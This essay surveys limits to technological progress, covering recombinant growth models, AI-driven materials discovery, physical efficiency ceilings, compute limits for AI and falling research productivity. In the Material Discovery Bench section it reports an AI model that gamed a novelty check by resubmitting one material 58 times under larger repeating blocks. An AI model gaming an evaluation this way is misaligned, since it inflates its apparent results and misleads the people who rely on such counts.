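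A cow is an extremely valuable arrangement of ordinary atoms. Romer infers that an "unimaginably large number" of other valuable arrangements remain undiscovered. This is reasonable given how many other species evolution has produced, but the number cannot be established from the cow. Evolution also took hundreds of millions of years of trial and error to produce a cow, which is equally good evidence that such arrangements are hard to find.

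In *Recombinant Growth*, Weitzman (1998) turned the idea into a model of economic growth. He compared research to an agricultural station that crosses existing plant varieties to breed better ones, which can then be crossed themselves. Research produces ideas that become ingredients for further research, so the supply of ingredients grows even if the number of elements is fixed.

Suppose researchers start with 20 ideas, try every new pair, and find that one pair in ten produces another useful idea. The 190 pairs yield 19 new ideas, for a total of 39. The next rounds bring the total to about 94, then 457, then 10,000, then more than five million. Growth this fast would soon overwhelm any economy, but income per person has grown at a fairly steady rate for about a century.

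Weitzman's explanation is that research takes effort. As *Taking a stab at some psychohistory* describes his model, people at first have enough resources to investigate every possible idea, and progress accelerates. But pairs multiply much faster than income, so people soon have more pairs than they can afford to test. A simple version shows what happens next. If an economy spends a share s of its income on research, each test costs c, a fraction p of tests succeed, and income is proportional to the number of ideas, then both grow at a rate of:

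g = ps/c

The number of untested pairs does not appear in this formula, so doubling it would not change the growth rate, whereas halving the cost of a test would double the rate. Weitzman concluded that the ultimate limit lies in people's ability to "process an abundance of potentially new ideas into usable form".

In Weitzman's model, AI can raise p by predicting which combinations are worth testing and lower c by running experiments cheaply. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2019), in *Finding Needles in Haystacks*, built a growth model around AI as a search tool of this kind. According to Jones, they kept growth from becoming explosive by assuming that extra combinations eventually stop producing extra ideas. So their model is not evidence that explosive growth is impossible.

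### The best of many draws

Weitzman counted ideas, but people usually want only the best recipe for a given job. Jones therefore asked how the quality of the best recipe rises as researchers test more recipes.

Let K be the number of recipes tested, Z the quality of the best one, and F̄(x) the probability that a new recipe is better than x. Jones assumes the qualities are independent draws from one fixed distribution. The probability that none of the K recipes is better than x is then (1 − F̄(x))^K. If x is the quality at which F̄(x) = m/K, this becomes (1 − m/K)^K, which approaches e^(−m) as K grows. The distribution of K × F̄(Z) therefore approaches a fixed distribution with an average of 1.

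After K recipes have been tried, the chance that the next one beats the best so far is about 1/K, whatever the distribution. Jones compares this to the weather. In a stable climate, after K days of temperature readings, the chance of a new record the next day is also about 1/K.

How much each record improves on the last does depend on the distribution of quality. Suppose the probability that a recipe's quality exceeds x is F̄(x) = e^(−x), so that very good recipes are extremely rare. The best quality among K tested recipes is then about ln K, or roughly 7 after a thousand recipes, 14 after a million and 21 after a billion. If the number of recipes tested grows by a constant percentage each year, the best quality rises by only a constant amount each year, so its percentage growth falls towards zero.

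Jones's main result is that combinations can restore exponential growth. If each of N ingredients can be either included in a recipe or left out, there are 2^N recipes, and the quality of the best one is about ln(2^N), or 0.69N, which is proportional to the number of ingredients. If researchers master 2 per cent more ingredients each year and evaluate every recipe that uses them, the best quality also rises by 2 per cent a year.

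This works only if the tail of the distribution has roughly the right thickness. In the table, g is the yearly growth rate of N, and the expressions leave out constants:

| Distribution of quality | Best of K recipes | Long-run growth with 2^N recipes |
|---|---|---|
| Pareto (thick tail) | K^(1/β) | Explosive |
| Lognormal | e^√(ln K) | Keeps accelerating |
| Exponential | ln K | g |
| Normal | √(ln K) | g/2 |
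| Gompertz (very thin tail) | ln(ln K) | Fades towards zero |

Jones points out that many familiar distributions give steady growth. But nobody has measured the quality of all possible recipes, so there is no strong reason to expect one of these distributions rather than another. Naudé (2026), in *To Infinity and Beyond! Anthropocentric Stories of Innovation and Growth*, argues that growth continues only under very special conditions and that economists have neglected the energy it requires.

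Steady growth also requires the number of ingredients to keep rising, so the elements alone would not be enough. With 118 ingredients and the exponential distribution, the best quality stops at about 82, less than twice what 60 ingredients would give. Like Weitzman, Jones avoids this limit by letting new ideas serve as ingredients. The number of elements matters little in either model because inventors build with transistors, enzymes and software as well as atoms.

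### Whether anyone could test so many recipes

Jones's model requires researchers to evaluate an implausibly large number of recipes. Adding one ingredient to a set of 100 creates 2^100 new recipes, or about 10^30. Jones suggests that people can dismiss most of these at a glance, as chess grandmasters do with bad moves, and that only the good ideas take time.

That is plausible, but the theorem assumes that the qualities of different recipes are independent, so experience with one would be no guide to the next. A grandmaster, by contrast, can ignore a move because it resembles others that failed. If similar recipes do have similar qualities, researchers can search much faster, but they also have fewer than 2^N separate chances of a breakthrough. Jones leaves correlated recipes to future research.

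Jones's evidence comes mainly from patents. An earlier model by the economist Samuel Kortum assumed a Pareto distribution, in which each record beats the last by a similar percentage on average, so a constant flow of records produces steady growth. With a thinner tail, the percentage gains shrink, and steady growth requires more and more records. The United States granted its own inventors about 40,000 patents in each of 1915, 1950 and 1985, as Kortum's model predicts. By 2019 it was granting them 186,000 a year, but economic growth had not sped up to match. The number of patents that researchers classed as breakthroughs rose more than twentyfold over the twentieth century. These figures favour Jones only weakly, because legal reforms may have changed what a patent represents and the number of breakthroughs rose in bursts.

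Drug research shows more directly that inventors reuse old ingredients. *Innovation through Recombination* (Teng, 2025) breaks down patented anti-allergy drugs into functional groups, the clusters of atoms that largely determine how a molecule behaves. Of the new drugs from 1990 to 2010, 79 per cent combined known groups in a new way and only 13 per cent contained a new group. Among drugs that reached clinical trials, those with a new group attracted more citations and raised the owner's share price more. Teng's model implies that without recombination, growth would fall by 80 per cent at first and eventually to zero, because new groups get steadily harder to find. This supports the idea that an industry can keep producing new drugs from a limited set of ingredients for decades, but it does not show that the later drugs are much better than the earlier ones.

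### If physics caps quality

Jones's result about exponential growth assumes that quality has no upper limit, but for many tasks physics sets a ceiling.

In the simplest case, a recipe's quality is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the ceiling. The expected quality of the best of K recipes is then K/(K + 1). The chance that the next recipe sets a record is still about 1/K, so the expected number of records is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/K, which grows without limit as K increases.

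These figures change a great deal if a recipe has to do well in several ways at once. A battery, for example, has to be cheap, light, safe and durable, and it may be only as good as its worst feature. The last column assumes that each recipe has ten independent scores between 0 and 1 and that its quality is the lowest of them:

| Recipes tested | Expected number of records | Expected best with one score | Expected best with the lowest of ten scores |
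|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.9 | 0.91 | 0.25 |
| 1,000 | 7.5 | 0.999 | 0.52 |
| 1,000,000 | 14.4 | 0.999999 | 0.76 |

When recipes are ranked by a single score, researchers set almost as many records between the thousandth recipe and the millionth as in the first thousand. But those later records together raise quality by only 0.1 per cent, so users of the product would notice no improvement even though a count of discoveries would suggest a thriving field.

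With ten scores the ceiling is the same, but it takes many more recipes to get near it. Trying a thousand recipes gets about halfway, and trying a trillion reaches only 0.94. A ceiling therefore guarantees that gains will eventually shrink, but when that happens depends on how rare nearly perfect recipes are. Each ceiling also applies to only one task, and an invention that creates a new task, as the telephone did, starts at the bottom of a different scale.

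### Two centuries of new compounds

Chemists show no sign of running out of compounds. In 2019 Eugenio Llanos and colleagues analysed millions of reactions in the Reaxys database and found that the number of new compounds reported each year grew by about 4.4 per cent a year from 1800 to 2015, doubling roughly every 16 years. The world wars interrupted this growth only briefly, and new chemical theories did not change its long-run rate. But the new compounds were concentrated in a few combinations of elements, and a compound counts as new even if nobody ever uses it.

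New kinds of structure have become rarer among inorganic crystals. *Computed materials proposals depart from the structural memory of experimental discovery* (Nguyen, Cao and colleagues, 2026) grouped 167,500 database entries into families with similar structures. In the 1930s, 40.2 per cent of entries started a new family, compared with only 2.6 per cent in the 2010s.

Part of this fall would happen even if chemists were not running out of new families, because the first member of any family always comes before the rest. To allow for this, Nguyen and colleagues shuffled the publication dates 200 times. From the 1970s onwards, the real entries started new families more often than the shuffled ones did. Chemists also tend to add many compounds to a family once somebody finds a reason to study it. One family of copper-based superconductors has 378 members, all dating from after the discovery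 of high-temperature superconductivity in 1986. The number of known compounds in a family may therefore depend as much on chemists' interest as on how many compounds can exist.

### Materials proposed by AI

AI has made it much easier to propose new materials. In 2023 Google DeepMind announced that its GNoME system had found 2.2 million new crystal structures that should be stable, about nine times as many as the crystal database now holds. The chemists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri examined the proposals and found little evidence of materials that were new, credible and useful.

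Nguyen and colleagues compared a public sample of 5,000 GNoME structures with the historical record. None had the same chemical formula as anything in the crystal database since 1980, and many contained unusual mixtures of five or six elements. Only 36 per cent belonged to a structural family known by 2010, compared with 61 per cent of the crystals that experimenters went on to make. Structures from conventional computer searches were just as far from known families, so the gap is between calculation and experiment rather than between AI and human chemists. A structure far from known families may be a real novelty or impossible to make, and this comparison does not show which.

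Robots can make some proposed materials quickly. The A-Lab, an automated laboratory in California, attempted 57 compounds in 17 days and at first reported about 40 successes. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) describes a 2026 correction that upheld 36 of 40 and marked the other four inconclusive. The correction also narrowed the claim of novelty, since the compounds were new to the system that predicted them but not necessarily to science.

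The results from 2025 and 2026 also include huge numbers of proposed materials but only a handful of confirmed ones. 赵 (2026), in *学者用AI预测超导材料，4种已合成并存在超导性*, reports on ElementsClaw, an AI agent from Chinese universities and Alibaba's research academy. It screened 2.4 million crystal structures in 28 hours of graphics-processor time and predicted 68,000 superconductors. The team made four of them, and all four were superconductors. At that speed, 1,000 processors would need about a week to screen as many crystals as there are recipes in Romer's corrected list. The laboratory work takes much longer, and predicting a material's properties from a known structure is easier than finding out which structure a new mixture will form.

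None of the four is an obvious improvement on existing superconductors. The best works only below 6.5 kelvin (degrees above absolute zero), whereas the niobium–titanium wire in hospital scanners works up to about 9 kelvin and some copper-based materials work above 90. All four also contain rhenium, one of the rarest metals in the Earth's crust. *研究人员借助AI技术发现两种新型超导体*, a report by 朱 and 徐 (2026) for the news agency Xinhua, describes a separate project in which an international team that included Aalto University in Finland used AI to narrow down candidates, calculated which were promising, and then made two new superconductors. The researchers think the method could eventually screen billions of materials.

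Other predictions have failed in the laboratory. *Guided Diffusion for the Discovery of New Superconductors* (2025) reports that several samples intended to be complex ordered compounds turned out to be simple alloys, with the atoms in no particular order. These samples had the predicted formula but not the predicted structure, so calculations based on that structure are of little use for understanding the alloys that formed.

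General-purpose AI models have had even more trouble with the step from design to manufacture. In *Material Discovery Bench*, a 2026 test by the start-up Discovered Materials, seven models tried to design materials that would carry heat out of stacked computer chips. More than 500 designs met the targets in simulation, but only one, from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, came with a manufacturing method that the grader considered plausible. The start-up was still trying to make that material when it published the results. The grader was an AI model calibrated by human experts, so the exact score is uncertain. Newer models may do better.

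The same test shows that a count of new materials can be unreliable. In an earlier run, Claude Fable 5 submitted one material 58 times by describing it with larger and larger repeating blocks, and the novelty check accepted these descriptions as different crystals.

AI has been more immediately useful where the list of recipes is short and testing is automatic. Peter Attia and colleagues used it to search 224 ways of fast-charging a battery. The system predicted each battery's lifetime from its first charging cycles and chose which method to try next, so the search took 16 days instead of more than 500. Every ingredient in those recipes was already available, and the gain came entirely from faster testing, as Weitzman's model would predict.

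### What would settle the question

If Bekenstein's limit is correct, the strict question is already settled. How the quality of recipes varies is still unknown, and experiments can reveal only part of that. After a million tests, the chance that the next recipe beats the best so far is about one in a million. Researchers would therefore know almost nothing about recipes of a quality found only once in a billion.

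Researchers could learn more from the recipes they can try by recording failures as well as successes. Nguyen and colleagues propose that a robotic laboratory attempt a planned sample of AI designs, some close to known materials and others very different, and measure how the success rate changes. If researchers also measured the quality of everything they made, they could plot the best result against the number of attempts. If the distribution of quality has an exponential tail, each tenfold increase in attempts would add about the same amount to the best result. With a Pareto tail, each increase would multiply the best result by about the same factor. If quality has a ceiling and the best result is already near it, each increase would add less than the one before.

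If performance gains levelled off, that could mean either that a limit was near or that better designs existed but were very rare. To tell whether a material or machine is close to the best possible, researchers need to calculate the limit on its performance from the laws of physics and compare it with what engineers have already achieved.

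## How far is today's technology from physical limits?

Wind turbines and the best solar cells have only about a fifth left to gain in efficiency, whereas computer chips use millions of times more energy than the laws of physics appear to require. The last column below is the ratio of the ceiling to present performance:

| Technology | Ceiling | Performance so far | Improvement left |
|---|---|---|---|
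| Solar cell with one light-absorbing material | 33.7 per cent | 29.1 per cent | 1.2 times |
| Wind turbine | 59.3 per cent | About 50 per cent | 1.2 times |
| Heat engine running at 1,600 °C | 85 per cent | 64.2 per cent | 1.3 times |
| Strength of a fibre | 130 gigapascals | 8 gigapascals | 16 times |
| Speed of a spacecraft | 299,792 km per second | 191 km per second | 1,600 times |
| 8-bit arithmetic per joule of energy | 3 × 10^19 operations | 10^13 operations | 3 million times |

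### Engines, solar cells and wind turbines

A heat engine turns part of the heat from a hot source into work and releases the rest into colder surroundings. The second law of thermodynamics limits the share it can turn into work. If T_h is the temperature of the source and T_c that of the surroundings, both in kelvin, the highest possible efficiency is:

1 − T_c/T_h

The Carnot limit is the largest share of heat that an engine can turn into work between two given temperatures. Gas burns in a modern turbine at roughly 1,600 °C (1,873 kelvin), so with surroundings at 15 °C (288 kelvin), the limit is about 85 per cent. According to Modern Power Systems, the Keadby 2 power station in Lincolnshire set the efficiency record of 64.18 per cent in May 2024. The first commercial power station, which opened in New York in 1882, managed about 2.5 per cent. Engineers have raised efficiency about 26-fold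 since then, and at this temperature they can raise it by at most another third.

A solar cell absorbs a photon, or particle of light, only if the photon carries at least a certain energy, called the band gap. Photons with less energy pass through, and those with more lose the excess as heat. Lowering the band gap therefore lets the cell absorb more photons but increases the energy each one loses as heat. William Shockley and Hans Queisser calculated the best compromise in 1961. The modern figure for their efficiency limit is 33.7 per cent, according to pv Europe's *LONGi lifts silicon-perovskite tandem cell efficiency to 35.5 percent*.

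The best cell of this kind, made of gallium arsenide, reached 29.1 per cent in 2018 and still held the record in *Solar Cell Efficiency Tables (Version 66)* (Green, Dunlop and colleagues, 2025). Silicon has reached 28.1 per cent, according to pv magazine's *All solar cell efficiencies at a glance* (2026). Silicon's own limit is only about 29.4 per cent because its band gap is not ideal. Panels on sale are further from this limit. PV Tech's *LONGi reports 35.5% efficiency for silicon-perovskite tandem solar cell* mentions a new commercial silicon panel that is 25.2 per cent efficient.

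A wind turbine cannot take all the energy from the wind, because the air would then stop behind the blades and block the air coming after it. Suppose the wind has slowed by a fraction a when it reaches the blades. In the standard theory it slows by 2a in total, and the turbine captures this share of its energy:

4a(1 − a)²

A wind turbine can capture at most 16/27, or 59.3 per cent, of the wind's kinetic energy. This maximum, called the Betz limit, occurs when the wind has slowed by one third at the rotor. Most turbines capture about 50 per cent, according to a University of Michigan (2026) fact sheet.

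Even this ceiling depends on simplifying assumptions. The standard theory ignores turbulence, which mixes the slow air behind the turbine with faster air around it. *Generalised actuator disk theory* (2025) adds this mixing and finds that the maximum rises slightly above 16/27. The correction is too small to change the outlook for wind power, but it shows that the reliability of a calculated ceiling depends on the model used.

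Efficiency is only one measure of progress. The price of solar panels fell by about 90 per cent during the 2010s, while their typical efficiency rose by perhaps a third.

### Fibres and spacecraft

The strength of a material without defects depends on the bonds between its atoms, and carbon forms some of the strongest. In 2008 researchers at Columbia University pressed a diamond tip into flawless flakes of graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick, and found that the graphene broke at about 130 gigapascals. Toray's T1200, a commercial carbon fibre announced in 2023, breaks at about 8 gigapascals.

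Most of the gap between a fibre's actual strength and its theoretical limit comes from flaws. Stress concentrates at the tip of a crack, so a fibre breaks at its worst defect, and a longer fibre is likely to contain a worse one. In 2018 a team in Beijing made bundles of carbon nanotubes, a few centimetres long, that withstood more than 80 gigapascals. Short samples can reach at least half the theoretical limit, but nobody can yet make a long cable that strong.

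NASA's Parker Solar Probe reached about 191 kilometres a second in December 2024, about a 1,600th of the speed of light, and matched that speed on later passes of the Sun. It gained most of its speed by falling towards the Sun. Voyager 1, the fastest craft leaving the solar system, travels at about 17 kilometres a second.

The ratio of speeds understates how much harder it is to go faster. A rocket that expels its exhaust at speed u needs a starting mass e^(v/u) times its final mass to reach speed v. The best chemical rockets in use have an exhaust speed of about 4.5 kilometres a second. To reach 191 kilometres a second without help from gravity, such a rocket would need more than 10^18 tonnes of fuel for each tonne of spacecraft. This constraint comes from chemical rockets, since relativity allows far higher speeds.

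### Getting past a ceiling by changing the method

Engineers can often avoid a limit by building a different kind of device. The Shockley–Queisser limit applies to solar cells with a single band gap. A tandem cell has two band gaps. Its top layer absorbs the high-energy photons, and the layer below absorbs many of those that pass through. Less energy turns into heat, so the limit rises to about 43 per cent for a cell made of silicon and perovskite, a family of cheap crystals. In July 2026 the Chinese manufacturer LONGi announced a tandem cell with an efficiency of 35.5 per cent, which is above the limit for a single band gap.

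Adding more layers raises the efficiency limit again. A five-layer cell reached 38.8 per cent in 2013, and the theoretical limit for infinitely many layers in ordinary sunlight is about 68 per cent. Each extra layer makes the cell harder to manufacture, so five-layer cells have not replaced silicon on rooftops.

Fuel cells similarly avoid the Carnot limit by turning chemical energy into electricity without first turning it all into heat. *Reverion power plant achieves world record efficiency* (2025) describes a container-sized German plant that reached 74.2 per cent efficiency with biogas. In it, the engineer Hartmut Spliethoff says people still regard about 65 per cent as the upper limit for thermal power plants. The theoretical limit for a fuel cell running on methane, the main fuel in biogas, is close to 100 per cent by the usual measure.

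Changing the method a technology uses removes the limits specific to the old method, but other limits then apply. For example, a rocket has to carry fuel to accelerate its own fuel. A spacecraft with a thin sail would avoid this problem if a powerful laser on Earth pushed it. But the sail still could not exceed the speed of light, and a fuel cell still could not produce more energy than it received.

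### The least energy needed to erase a bit

In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer identified a minimum energy cost for erasing information. Suppose a memory cell holds either 0 or 1 with equal probability, and a computer resets it to 0 whatever it held before. The calculation then has three steps:

1. The entropy of a system with W equally likely states is k ln W, where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin. Erasure reduces the cell's possible states from two to one, so its entropy falls by k ln 2.
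2. Total entropy cannot fall, so the entropy of the surroundings must rise by at least k ln 2.
3. Raising the entropy of surroundings at temperature T by that amount requires heat of at least kT ln 2.

At 300 kelvin, or about 27 °C, the minimum energy needed to erase one bit is 1.38 × 10^-23 × 300 × 0.693, or about 2.9 × 10^-21 joules. One joule, roughly the energy needed to lift an apple one metre, could therefore erase about 3.5 × 10^20 bits.

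Cooling a computer on Earth does not reduce the minimum total energy it needs. The limit falls in proportion to the computer's temperature, but a refrigerator has to pump the heat out to the warm surroundings, and even a perfect one would use exactly as much energy as the cooling saved. In deep space, where the surroundings are at about 2.7 kelvin, the limit would be about 110 times lower.

Real computers erase bits constantly. *Energy-Efficient Algorithms* (2016) explains that an AND gate, which outputs 1 only if both its inputs are 1, loses the exact values of its inputs whenever it outputs 0. But most of the energy a chip uses today is unrelated to Landauer's limit. In *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) estimated that one 16-bit arithmetical operation takes about 150 femtojoules (a femtojoule is 10^-15 joules), while fetching one bit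 from main memory takes about 5,000. Fetching a 16-bit number therefore takes about 500 times as much energy as calculating with it.

Supercomputers built for scientific work are further from the limit than AI chips, because they use 64-bit numbers. The most efficient machine in the June 2025 list from TOP500 (2025) performed 72.73 billion operations per joule. If each operation has to erase about 80 bits, that machine could in principle become about 60 million times more efficient. The top three machines in the June 2026 list from TOP500 (2026) had the same basic design.

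### Computing without erasing

Landauer's limit applies only to operations that lose information, so a computer could avoid it by losing none. The Toffoli gate, for example, has three inputs and three outputs. The first two bits pass through unchanged, and the third flips only if both of the others are 1. If the third bit starts at 0, it ends up as the AND of the first two. Applying the gate again restores the original bits, so no information is lost.

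In 1973 Charles Bennett showed that a computer could carry out any calculation with reversible steps like this one. The steps leave behind intermediate results, which would eventually fill the memory. Bennett's solution is to copy the answer and then run the calculation backwards, which frees the memory by undoing the intermediate results rather than erasing them.

The circuits must also be charged and discharged gradually, so that they recover their electrical energy instead of releasing it as heat. In simple circuits of this type, running at half the speed roughly halves the energy lost per operation. But engineers would need twice as many circuits to do the same work in the same time, so the energy savings have to outweigh the cost of the extra hardware. Errors set another limit, because a computer has to erase the information about each error it corrects. Reversible computing could push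 energy use below Landauer's limit for ordinary logic, but a real machine would still use some energy.

### Lloyd's ultimate laptop

Even a perfectly reversible computer has a maximum speed. Lloyd, in *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, calculated it for a computer with a mass of one kilogram and a volume of one litre. Quantum mechanics sets a minimum time for a system with energy E to change from one distinguishable state to another. If ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π, the maximum number of operations per second is therefore:

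2E/(πħ)

A one-kilogram computer has an energy of 9 × 10^16 joules (E = mc²), which allows at most 5.4 × 10^50 operations a second. Lloyd estimated that it could store about 2 × 10^31 bits. Compressing it into a black hole would cut its memory to about 4 × 10^16 bits without making it faster, because the maximum speed depends only on energy.

This laptop is unlikely ever to be built, because all its matter would have to turn into energy, making its memory resemble a thermonuclear explosion. Even if it made only one error in every ten billion operations, removing the errors would take about 4 × 10^26 watts, slightly more than the Sun's output.

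Lloyd's figure for ordinary matter is more relevant. If every atomic nucleus in a kilogram stored one bit and ordinary electromagnetic forces performed the operations, the computer could perform about 10^40 operations a second. An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, performs about 10^15 arithmetical operations a second. Even if each arithmetical operation counts as several thousand elementary steps, the chip is more than 20 orders of magnitude below Lloyd's figure. But reading the computer's entire memory through any normal connection would take thousands of years, so the comparison is a poor guide to how useful such a machine would be.

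### Forethought's estimate for AI

In February 2025 the research organisation Forethought tried to add up all the room for improvement in AI. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?*, measured it in effective compute, which counts better software as if it were extra hardware. They called the work a rough research note and set aside human constraints such as regulation. Some parts rest on well-established physics and others are guesses:

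| Source of improvement | Orders of magnitude | Firmest part | Main guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 13 | Human brains learn from limited computation | How far software could surpass the brain |
| Chip technology | 6 | Landauer's limit | Bits erased per operation |
| Chip production on Earth | 5 | Sunlight reaching the Earth | Share of energy that would go to AI |
| Solar power in space | 9 | Output of the Sun | That anyone could capture nearly all of it |

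The software estimate starts with the computation in a human lifetime of learning, which Davidson and colleagues put at 10^24 operations. A brain running at 10^15 operations a second would perform that many in about 30 years. Nobody has measured the brain's speed in these units, and published estimates differ by several orders of magnitude.

They then projected that OpenAI would train GPT-6 with 10^29 operations, assuming the increase from GPT-4 to GPT-6 would match that from GPT-2 to GPT-4. If GPT-6 used each computation as well as a person does, it would have needed 100,000 times as much training, a gap of five orders of magnitude. The note still uses this projection, which was made before the model existed. If the real figure were 10^27, the gap would be three orders of magnitude, and the total for software would fall from 13 orders of magnitude to 11.

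The other eight are even less certain. Davidson and colleagues argue that the brain is not the best possible learner, because people spend little of their lives in focused study, much of what they learn from is poor, and evolution searched blindly for the brain's design. These are good reasons to think that a better learner is possible, but they do not show how much better. Davidson and colleagues estimate that improvements on the brain could add between 4 and 12 orders of magnitude, and they use the middle of that range, although its top is 100 million times its bottom.

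Taken literally, a gain of 13 orders of magnitude would let someone train an equivalent of the projected GPT-6 with 10^16 operations, which an H100 could perform in about ten seconds. That would allow only 1,000 operations per word if the training text contained 10 trillion words. The gain would be possible only if AI learned from far fewer words, as people do, or if most of the improvement appeared only in much larger training runs.

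Ho and colleagues estimated that the present type of chip could become about 200 times more energy-efficient. They considered the energy used to switch transistors and charge wires, and the energy lost to leakage current. Their range for switching alone runs from 3.3 × 10^14 to 1.1 × 10^18 operations per joule, so the figure of 200 is very approximate. They also gave Landauer's limit at 300 kelvin as 4 × 10^-21 joules, which is kT rather than kT ln 2, but this error is tiny compared with the other uncertainties.

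The larger figure comes from Landauer's limit. Davidson and colleagues assumed that multiplying or adding two 8-bit numbers would erase about ten bits, since 16 bits go in and 8 come out, and intermediate steps erase a few more. That gives about 3 × 10^19 operations per joule, compared with about 10^13 today, a difference of 6.5 orders of magnitude.

Ordinary logic probably erases more than ten bits. A standard circuit for multiplying two 8-bit numbers contains 64 AND gates and 56 adders. If each discards about one bit, the multiplication erases around 120 bits, and the limit falls roughly tenfold. A circuit that erased only ten bits would have to be mostly reversible.

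The need for reliability further reduces the possible improvement. Random heat can easily flip a bit if the energy barrier between 0 and 1 is only kT ln 2, so Ho and colleagues expect ordinary transistors to need one or two orders of magnitude more energy. The limit also leaves out the energy used by wires, which has barely fallen per centimetre in decades. An improvement of six orders of magnitude is therefore optimistic for chips that use ordinary logic, although reversible computing might eventually allow more.

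The estimate for chip production on Earth is based on how much energy chips could use. Davidson and colleagues guessed that AI chips' share of the world's electricity, then 0.1 to 0.3 per cent, could rise a hundredfold. They added that solar power on Earth could increase the economy's energy supply about 3,000-fold. Together these give a 300,000-fold increase, or about 5.5 orders of magnitude, which they rounded down to 5.

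The factor of 3,000 would be hard to achieve. The world uses nearly 20 terawatts of energy in all forms, and 3,000 times that is about 60 per cent of the sunlight that reaches the Earth's surface. No solar cell described above is that efficient. If the factor applies only to electricity, panels that are 30 per cent efficient would still have to cover over a third of the planet, more than all its land. Rounding down to 5 removes about two-thirds of the total, so the final figure is physically possible but would leave little room for anything else.

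The last nine orders of magnitude come from capturing nearly all the Sun's light in space. This is physically possible, since the Sun emits about two billion times as much energy as reaches the Earth, but the collectors would be very hard to build. Surrounding the Sun at the Earth's distance with collectors weighing one kilogram per square metre would require a mass equal to most of Mercury's. Only a civilisation close to technological maturity could plausibly build them.

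Adding the first three estimates gives 24 orders of magnitude, and solar power in space raises the total to 33. Software accounts for more than half of the 24, but its estimate has the least basis in physics, because no known law of nature fixes how much computation an AI system needs to learn something.

### Limits that nobody has proved

Computer scientists have often treated a long failure to find a faster method as evidence that none exists. Two of the best-known cases were 3SUM and all-pairs shortest paths. 3SUM is the problem of deciding whether any three numbers in a list of n add up to zero, and textbook methods take about n² steps. All-pairs shortest paths is the problem of finding the shortest route between every two points in a network of n points, and textbook methods take about n³ steps. After decades of work, researchers had found only slight improvements, and many assumed that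 the exponents 2 and 3 could not be lowered.

Both assumptions were wrong. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) solves 3SUM in about n^1.9992 steps and all-pairs shortest paths in about n^2.9995. Anthropic's Claude discovered the algorithm, and the two computer scientists then simplified and strengthened it. Claude also checked the main results with Lean.

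The method multiplies two grids of numbers but calculates only a chosen few of the entries in the result. In *A simplified proof of polynomial improvements for 3SUM and APSP*, Karingula and Lovett (2026) explain why this saves work, using a simpler version of the method. Each entry is the sum of six products from a shared pool, minus one product that belongs to that entry alone. Each shared product is used in many entries, so the pool can contain far fewer products than there are entries. The algorithm repeats this step on smaller and smaller blocks.

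The practical gain is negligible so far. For a list of a billion numbers, changing the exponent from 2 to 1.9992 reduces the number of steps by less than 2 per cent, and the new method's overheads could easily cancel that. The number of steps would halve only for a list of about 10^376 numbers, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. But even a tiny improvement refutes the assumption that no improvement of this kind was possible.

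The result affects many other problems, because researchers had spent years proving that a faster method for one would give a faster method for another. They had mostly used these links as evidence that the problems were hard, but after this result the same links led to faster methods for others, including a standard way of comparing the structures of RNA molecules.

Some related assumptions remain open, including the strong exponential time hypothesis, which Alman and Vassilevska Williams did not refute and nobody has proved. It implies that, for formulas built from n true-or-false variables, no general method is much faster than trying all 2^n combinations of values to find one that makes the formula true.

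Mathematicians had proved that 3SUM needs about n² steps for a restricted class of methods, which can only test the sign of simple sums of three numbers from the list. The new algorithm is outside that class, so the proof still stands, just as the Shockley–Queisser limit still applies to solar cells with one band gap. For computers in general, the only obvious minimum for 3SUM is about n steps, the time needed to read the list. For a list of a million numbers, n² is a million times n, and nobody knows how much of that difference better algorithms could eliminate.

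### What would sharpen the estimates

For chips, the most useful experiment would be to build a reversible processor, run a practical task on it, and measure all the energy it used, including the power supply and cooling. If it used less energy than the best ordinary chip at the same task, engineers would have good reason to look beyond the 200-fold estimate. Better measurements of the energy spent on wires and memory would also help, because that energy could limit a chip's efficiency even if its logic were close to Landauer's limit.

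For software, researchers could train AI systems of several sizes with old and new methods and measure how much computation each needs to reach the same level of skill. This would show whether efficiency gains are similar at every scale or appear mainly in large systems. Forethought's starting point would also be more certain if OpenAI published how much computation it used to train GPT-6.

Such measurements would show how quickly software is improving, but not the limit to that improvement. To find the limit, theorists would need to prove the minimum amount of computation any system needs to learn a given skill. Carnot found a comparable limit for the efficiency of heat engines, which applies even to engines nobody has designed yet. There is no such theorem for learning in general, so the figure of 13 orders of magnitude could be far too high or far too low.

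## Do discoveries get harder to make as they are used up?

Computer chips could become millions of times more energy-efficient before reaching physical limits, yet chipmakers need far more research for each improvement than they did in 1971. Economists have found similar trends in farming, medicine and the US economy as a whole. They disagree about the cause, and several possible causes are unrelated to any shortage of discoveries left to make.

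### What Bloom and colleagues measured

The best-known evidence comes from Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*. According to Clancy, in *Innovation gets (mostly) harder*, the paper was ostensibly a test of certain models of economic growth. In those models, a fixed amount of research keeps technology improving at a fixed percentage rate. Bloom and colleagues therefore calculated:

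Research productivity = yearly percentage growth ÷ effective number of researchers

The effective number of researchers equals research and development (R&D) spending divided by the wage of a highly educated worker. The OECD points out that this is not a headcount, because the spending also pays for equipment and materials.

Chips are the simplest case. From 1971 to 2014, the number of transistors on a chip grew by a steady 35 per cent or so a year, but the effective number of researchers working on the problem rose 18-fold. Each researcher in 2014 therefore contributed one-eighteenth as much percentage growth as a researcher in 1971. The other results were similar:

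| Field | Measure of progress | Period | Fall in research productivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chips | Growth in transistors per chip | 1971–2014 | 18-fold |
| Corn, soybeans, cotton and wheat | Growth in yield | 1969–2009 | 4- to 52-fold, depending on the crop |
| Cancer and heart disease | Years of life saved | 1970s–2000s | 1.2- to 25-fold, depending on the disease and method |
| Whole US economy | Growth in total factor productivity | 1930s–2000s | 41-fold |

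Total factor productivity is the part of economic output that the amounts of labour and capital do not explain. Its growth has slowed since the 1930s, while research effort has risen more than 20-fold. Bloom and colleagues concluded that the United States has to double its research effort every 13 years to keep growth steady.

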